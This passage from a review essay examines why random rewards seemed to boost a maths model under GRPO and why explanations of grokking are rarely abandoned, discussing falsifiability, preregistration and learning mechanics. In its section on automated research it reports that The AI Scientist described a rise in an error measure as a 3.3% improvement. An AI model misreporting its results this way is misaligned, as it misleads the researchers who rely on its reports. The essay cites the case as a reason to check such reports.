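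Oertell, Zhan and colleagues changed the training algorithm instead. Two algorithms whose updates follow the true gradient on average raised accuracy under correct rewards and kept it flat under random ones, whereas GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a simple choice between two options with equal average rewards, GRPO drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start. So GRPO has a bias of the kind Shao and colleagues describe. However, comparing whole algorithms doesn't isolate the effect of clipping, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

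### Memorised problems and a low starting score

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model reproduced none. This is strong evidence that it had been trained on many of the MATH-500 problems.

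To test whether memorisation explains the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with 5 and 10 steps. Correct rewards improved it steadily. Random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

They conclude that contamination is the main cause, rather than the model's mathematical ability. The clean benchmark is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it differed in more than the absence of memorised problems. Long sums are a different kind of task from competition problems, and writing code without running it may not help with sums. The correct reward also changed, from 0 or 1 to a score that gave partial credit for close answers.

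Wu and colleagues also use clipping in their account. Memorised answers have high token probabilities, so a bias towards likely tokens would make the model produce them more often. The two explanations are compatible, since clipping could create the bias while contamination determines which answers it favours.

Shao and colleagues also tested on AIME 2025, which gives better evidence on real competition problems because the contest was held after the models' training data ended. The rewards that didn't use the true answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, much less than on MATH-500. The contest has only 30 problems, so each one accounts for 3.3 points.

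Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned the size of the gains. They compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results, and found that most of the papers had understated them. Other evaluations put Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 64% on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning. With that starting score, the 21.4-point gain would shrink to about 7 points. The true gain may be larger, because the trained model might also score higher in those evaluations.

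The starting score depends heavily on the prompt. Shao and colleagues found that meaningless placeholder text could raise it substantially. Wu and colleagues found that the apparent gain from training mostly brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score it already had without the standard chat format. Much of the training may therefore have taught the model to handle the test's format.

### What the later studies settled

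Chen and colleagues also found gains from random rewards in a Llama model that had been trained on a stronger model's answers. They take this as evidence that contamination doesn't explain the effect, but they describe both the original Llama model and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500, so the result shows only that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. Their stronger evidence is that a smaller Qwen model, which may also be contaminated, didn't gain much, so contamination alone may not be enough to produce the gains.

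Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B for signs that it was retrieving memorised answers. During training on incorrect rewards, the model became more confident of the right answers on MATH-500 but worse at predicting the full text of problem and answer. Copying internal values from the trained model into the original one reproduced much of the improvement, and layers 18 to 20 seemed especially important. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons in those layers raised or lowered the effect of contamination.

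This is the most direct evidence that the training brings out stored answers, but it has two weaknesses. Yan and colleagues treated a problem as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they wanted to show. Incorrect rewards also differ from random ones, because a wrong answer that many attempts agree on may be close to the right one. On the newer benchmark, the model improved on the same problems under correct, incorrect and random rewards, and Yan and colleagues attribute that small gain to better formatting.

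*Mirage or Method?* identifies a broader condition for such effects, which is that the model can already solve the tasks in at least one of several attempts. A model could meet this condition because it has memorised the answers or because it has a real but unreliable ability to solve the tasks.

In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi still described three competing explanations and considered the question open. It is fairly well established that clipping isn't necessary for the gains, that MATH-500 is a poor test of new ability in Qwen models, and that a single run with random rewards is weak evidence, because GRPO can drift up or down by chance. It is still unknown how much of the original 21.4-point gain came from formatting, code and memorised answers.

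### What made these causes testable

The most decisive tests concerned causes that an experimenter could set directly. Santurkar and colleagues added noise to a layer's inputs, and Kunstner and colleagues removed noise from the gradient by using all the data. They could also check that each intervention had worked before looking at the result, since the stability of the inputs and the noise in the gradient can be measured without knowing how well the network trained.

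Kunstner and colleagues searched for the best step size at each batch size. A step size that suits small batches may be poor for the whole dataset, so SGD might have lost for that reason if they had kept the same one throughout. The search made the comparison fairer, although it meant that the step size changed along with the batch size.

Contamination is harder to test, because nobody can remove a benchmark from what a trained model has learned. Researchers can change the test problems instead, but this introduces other differences. A cleaner experiment would train two models from scratch on the same text, with the benchmark added for only one, and then give both random rewards. Training small models would be affordable, but the smaller Qwen models gained less from random rewards, so the effect might not appear.

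## Why few explanations are given up, and what has been proposed

Experiments have narrowed many explanations of grokking and in-context learning, but researchers have dropped few altogether. Some of the reasons are logical and would apply even to impartial researchers. Others have to do with which studies take few resources and are easy to publish.

### How an explanation survives a failed prediction

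The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early 20th century that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions, such as the assumption that the instruments work. Suppose a hypothesis $H$ and auxiliary assumptions $A$ together imply a result $E$. If $E$ doesn't occur, at least one of them is false, but logic alone doesn't settle which:

$$(H \text{ and } A)\Rightarrow E,\qquad \text{not } E\Rightarrow (\text{not } H)\text{ or }(\text{not } A)$$

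In deep learning, the auxiliary assumptions often concern training settings such as the learning rate. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests that researchers state the acceptable ranges of these settings as auxiliary hypotheses, along with the main hypothesis. Otherwise they can always blame a failed prediction on a badly chosen setting.

A failed experiment counts more against an explanation when the researcher was surer that the settings were suitable. Suppose an explanation has a 50% chance of being true and, if true, guarantees the result under suitable settings. If the explanation is false or the settings are unsuitable, the result has a 20% chance of appearing. When it doesn't appear, a researcher who was 60% sure of the settings should lower the explanation's probability to about 29%, while one who was 95% sure should lower it to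 about 5%. Checking an intervention before looking at the outcome, as Santurkar and colleagues did with batch normalisation, therefore makes a failure much harder to blame on the settings.

Blaming a failed prediction on an auxiliary assumption is sometimes justified. Someone who predicted that Truong and colleagues' high-norm networks would generalise could have blamed the early failures on short training, and would have been right, because the networks did generalise when trained for longer.

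A counterexample refutes a general claim but usually doesn't rule out a narrower one. Networks can grok without slingshots, but slingshots may still explain grokking in some networks that have them. Other explanations are narrow from the start. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in models that aren't neural networks. It proposes a mechanism that relies on a penalty for complexity, but claims only that the mechanism may be necessary in some of the settings studied.

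Narrowing a claim is reasonable if people can test the new limits. For example, if the weight norm affects the delay only in networks where it sets the scale of the output, researchers can predict which new networks should show the effect. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite Karl Popper's objection to changes that only restore a theory's agreement with experiment and have no refutable consequences.

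Occasionally, one result discredits a whole family of explanations. Older theories attributed good performance on new data to limits on the patterns a model could fit. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and co-workers showed that ordinary neural networks can fit random labels, so such limits couldn't explain why the same networks do well on real data. An online essay about the result is titled *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, although its author has since become slightly more positive about one newer line of theory.

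Supporters of the older theories couldn't easily retreat to a narrower claim, because the experiment used the kind of network they most wanted to explain. In grokking research, hardly any particular network matters that much, so supporters of an explanation can easily concede that it doesn't cover a given network.

### Cheap experiments and the reward for novelty

Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that experiments on puzzles like grokking need only modest computing power and textbook knowledge, whereas much other work on neural networks needs expensive hardware and insider tricks. They see this as an advantage because people with few resources can contribute. These low requirements also make it easy to propose another explanation.

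Comparing explanations takes more work than proposing one. A researcher with a new explanation can start by showing that it fits a well-known result. A fair comparison with its rivals requires reproducing several other groups' networks and measurements, and Jeffares and van der Schaar note that researchers often have to recreate even the phenomenon for a new paper. The eleven headings in Bertolotti and Cazzola's survey of grokking make 55 pairs to compare, and a twelfth would add 11 more. A comparison may also find that both explanations are partly right, an unexciting result that is probably harder to publish.

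Interest in these puzzles is high. Jeffares and van der Schaar searched for papers that mention grokking, double descent or the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that would do as well as the whole if trained alone. They found 149 at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, 132 at ICML and 108 at ICLR, the other two leading conferences. Because they searched for exact phrases, the counts include passing mentions and don't measure how many papers proposed explanations.

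People can also keep believing an idea because it comes with an attractive picture. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) discusses saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. The maps often look convincing, but in one study the paper reviews, many of the methods for making them produced nearly the same map after the experimenters replaced all the network's weights with random ones. Such a map can't show what the network learned. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, often gave similar pictures.

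### Papers written by machine

Automated research makes it even easier to propose explanations. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system in which language models propose ideas, run experiments and write papers. One of its three ready-made starting programs trains small transformers on modular arithmetic to study grokking. Using four language models from 2024, the system produced 204 ideas and 96 complete papers on grokking for about $680 in total.

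Most of these papers were poor. An automated reviewer scored them on a scale where 4 means "borderline reject" and 5 means "borderline accept". The four models' papers averaged between 1.1 and 3.4, though the best paper scored 5. Yamada and colleagues also found that newer language models wrote better papers.

An earlier description of the system, *The AI Scientist* (2024), includes a machine-written paper that relates grokking to minimum description length, the principle that the best model of a dataset is the one that allows the shortest description of it. This resembles an explanation already in Bertolotti and Cazzola's survey, in which training moves towards simpler solutions. The machine-written paper differentiates its work from several earlier studies on the grounds that they don't address grokking. This comparison makes the idea look new, but doesn't help judge whether it explains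 grokking better than rival explanations do.

The AI Scientist also searches the literature and discards any idea too similar to existing work. This filter favours new explanations over replications, and perhaps over comparisons. The bias comes from the system's instructions, so people could instruct a similar system to test old explanations against one another. They would still need to check its reports, because in one paper on generating simple two-dimensional point patterns, the AI Scientist described a rise in an error measure from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement. However, the machine-written paper that scored well enough for acceptance at a conference workshop reported a negative result.

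### Narrow hypotheses and broad theories

Jeffares and van der Schaar think explaining such puzzles one at a time is mostly a poor use of effort. They argue that the puzzles rarely arise in practical systems, so solving one may help nobody. They distinguish narrow ad hoc hypotheses, which fit one phenomenon and imply little about anything else, from broad explanatory theories about how networks learn. Their prime-number account is an exaggerated example of a narrow hypothesis.

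Their example of a broad theory is the bias-variance trade-off, the textbook principle that a model's error on new data first falls and then rises as the model grows more complex. An engineer who relies on it stops enlarging a model once the error starts to rise. In double descent, the error falls again as the model keeps growing, which seemed to contradict the principle. Studying double descent led researchers to question whether the number of weights is a good measure of complexity, which matters well beyond the original experiments.

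The lottery ticket hypothesis has been less useful than people hoped. The original method has to train the large network to find the small subnetwork, so it saves no training, and attempts to find the subnetwork before training have made limited progress. Jonathan Frankle, who first proposed the hypothesis, said in 2023 that he didn't think people should be working on lottery tickets as a research area. Jeffares and van der Schaar still credit the idea with influencing research on how to remove unneeded weights.

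One proposal is for researchers to map where a phenomenon occurs, find out which settings affect it, and share code that reproduces it, much as the field shares benchmark datasets. The same proposal includes comparing explanations directly, registering predictions in advance and reporting negative results. Shared code would help with the disagreement over whether grokking needs weight decay, because anyone could test both claims on the same networks.

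One objection is that some people study puzzles purely out of curiosity. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that most researchers in the field want their work to be useful, and cite an analysis in which 96% of machine learning papers appealed to performance as a value. Another objection is that researchers already know they should look for broader lessons. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that most papers don't follow the practices this knowledge would suggest, though they admit that this judgement is subjective.

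The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can tell in advance which research will be useful. They reply that a noisy estimate is better than a random one, and that funding bodies already choose projects by expected impact. But that doesn't show that the funders' estimates are any good. The usefulness of one of their own examples would have been hard to predict. Prieto and colleagues studied the narrow question of why small networks fail to grok without weight decay, and the work led to a more stable alternative to the softmax.

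### Whether usefulness can replace truth

Jeffares and van der Schaar propose judging explanations by their usefulness as well as their truth. They argue that two equally accurate explanations can differ in how much they help people improve networks, and that usefulness then helps decide which one to pursue.

Usefulness is a poor guide to which explanation is true, because a method can work for reasons its inventors didn't understand. Batch normalisation speeds up training, but experiments by Santurkar and colleagues count against the original explanation of why. Similarly, StableMax might work by preventing rounding errors or by strengthening the training signal, and anyone who cared only whether it worked would have had little reason to find out which.

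A practical success supports an explanation if the explanation implied that the method would work and its rivals implied that it wouldn't. The success then counts as a novel prediction, and it would support the explanation just as strongly if the method had no practical use.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and 12 colleagues set out a more ambitious programme in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026). They argue that a theory they call learning mechanics is emerging. Like mechanics in physics, it would start from basic equations, here the equations of training, and describe coarse quantities such as the loss. They want it to make numerical predictions that experiments can refute, and to state where it stops applying.

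Their best practical example concerns the learning rate. In the usual set-up, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so engineers have to search for it again at each size. Theorists wrote the learning rate as

$$\eta=\eta_0\cdot(\text{width})^{c}$$

and worked out how such exponents must be set for a network to keep learning features however wide it becomes. With the resulting recipe, the best $\eta_0$ stays nearly constant, so engineers can find it on a small network and reuse it on a large one. The mathematics describes networks of unlimited width, however, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully account for how well the recipe works at ordinary widths.

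The hardest test they propose concerns scaling laws. As language models grow, their loss falls roughly as a power of their size $N$:

$$L\propto N^{-\alpha}$$

Many explanations imply a power law, so observing one doesn't favour any of them. Simon and colleagues therefore regard calculating the exponent $\alpha$ from first principles as a decisive test, and report that no theory can yet do this reliably in realistic settings. The predictions would have to be precise. Making a model ten times larger lowers the loss by 21% if $\alpha = 0.10$ and by 17% if $\alpha = 0.08$. For a model a thousand times larger, the reductions are 50% and 42%.

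A sympathetic online reply, *thoughts on learning mechanics*, explains that the exponent is a good target because this single number depends on the data, the architecture and the training method. The test would be stronger on a new kind of data, because researchers have already measured the exponents for common kinds and might adjust a theory to match them.

Sceptics object that this kind of theory has been hard to extend to the most advanced language models. Apart from rules for choosing settings, it has mostly explained results that were already known, and even the learning-rate recipe can be derived from much simpler models. Simon and colleagues concede that theorists understand only systems that are primitive compared with large language models, but they hope that theories of individual components will be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole.

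Even if the programme succeeds, it may not shorten the list of explanations for grokking. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in many small, handcrafted cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple picture of realistic networks. Modular addition on a table of 9,409 pairs is a very small, handcrafted task, so it may be one of those cases.

### Chamberlin, Platt and causes that interact

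In 1890, the American geologist Chamberlin warned in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* that researchers develop a "parental affection" for their own theories, which blinds them to other possibilities. His remedy, quoted in Geomorphology Research's *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, was to develop every tenable hypothesis and give each a fair place in the investigation. Applied to grokking, this would require researchers to work out what each rival explanation implies about an experiment as carefully as they do for their own.

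Chamberlin expected that several hypotheses would sometimes be right together. In his example, as summarised by the educational website SERC, the Great Lakes probably formed through a combination of stream erosion, glacial erosion and movements of the Earth's crust. His method works well when there are several causes, but a researcher who keeps every hypothesis may conclude only that they all contribute, without finding out how much each one matters or whether some can be rejected.

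John Platt's 1964 article "Strong Inference" emphasizes elimination. As *Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference* describes the method, researchers devise alternative hypotheses, design a crucial experiment that will exclude at least one of them, and carry it out. Then they repeat the process with the hypotheses that remain. Platt believed this method explained why some sciences advanced faster than others. *The Weakness of Strong Inference* (2001) objects that he never showed that the more successful sciences had used it more often.

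Platt's method is fast if exactly one hypothesis is true. If each experiment eliminates about half of the remaining explanations, four experiments can reduce eleven explanations to one. But if any combination of the eleven could be true, there are 2,047 possibilities, and the same process takes eleven experiments. Explanations are also harder to rule out cleanly when causes interact. In the comparison of Adam and SGD, for instance, no single factor explained the gap, so an experiment that removed one factor could easily have misled people about its importance.

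When causes interact, a better design is to test every combination of them switched on and off. Three causes require eight conditions, and eight causes require 256, or 2,560 training runs with ten random starts per condition. That many runs is feasible with small networks, since Bi and colleagues trained 6,500 of them on addition for a single study. In research on grokking, the main obstacle is varying each cause separately, because common controls such as weight decay change several at once.

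### Preregistration and joint tests

An experiment can rule out an explanation only if the explanation makes a definite prediction about the result. Preregistration is one way to make researchers commit to predictions in advance. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes the procedure for natural language processing research. Before starting a study, researchers publish a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, experimental design and planned analysis. They then follow the plan as closely as possible and report any departures from it.

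van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP Research*, argue for registered reports. In this format, reviewers assess the plan before the experiment, and the journal agrees in advance to publish the result whatever it is. This would remove one reason to avoid comparisons, since a finding that two explanations are both partly right would still get published.

Machine learning researchers have tried preregistration on a small scale. NeurIPS hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021, and the organisers presented it as an alternative way to publish (both workshops are cited in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, 2023). Truong's two preregistered tests on grokking show how it can help, since both went against the hypothesis.

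Researchers often can't specify good training settings before running any experiments. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* suggests that they could register the method they will use to choose the settings, or run preliminary experiments before registering a plan. Preliminary runs are a problem when the whole experiment takes little compute, because a researcher may have already seen the result, and the plan's time stamp wouldn't show this.

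A joint test would offer more protection. Supporters of rival explanations would design an experiment together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration. Neither side could then easily blame an unfavourable result on training settings it had approved. Both would also help choose the measurements. Supporters of induction heads, for example, might well have asked Yin and Steinhardt to select both kinds of head by the same criterion.

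For grokking, a joint test could train a model on half of the addition table, chosen to keep mirror-image pairs (a + b and b + a) together while covering as many different sums as a random half does. Tian and colleagues would have to predict the result beforehand or agree that it couldn't count for or against their account of low-loss regions.
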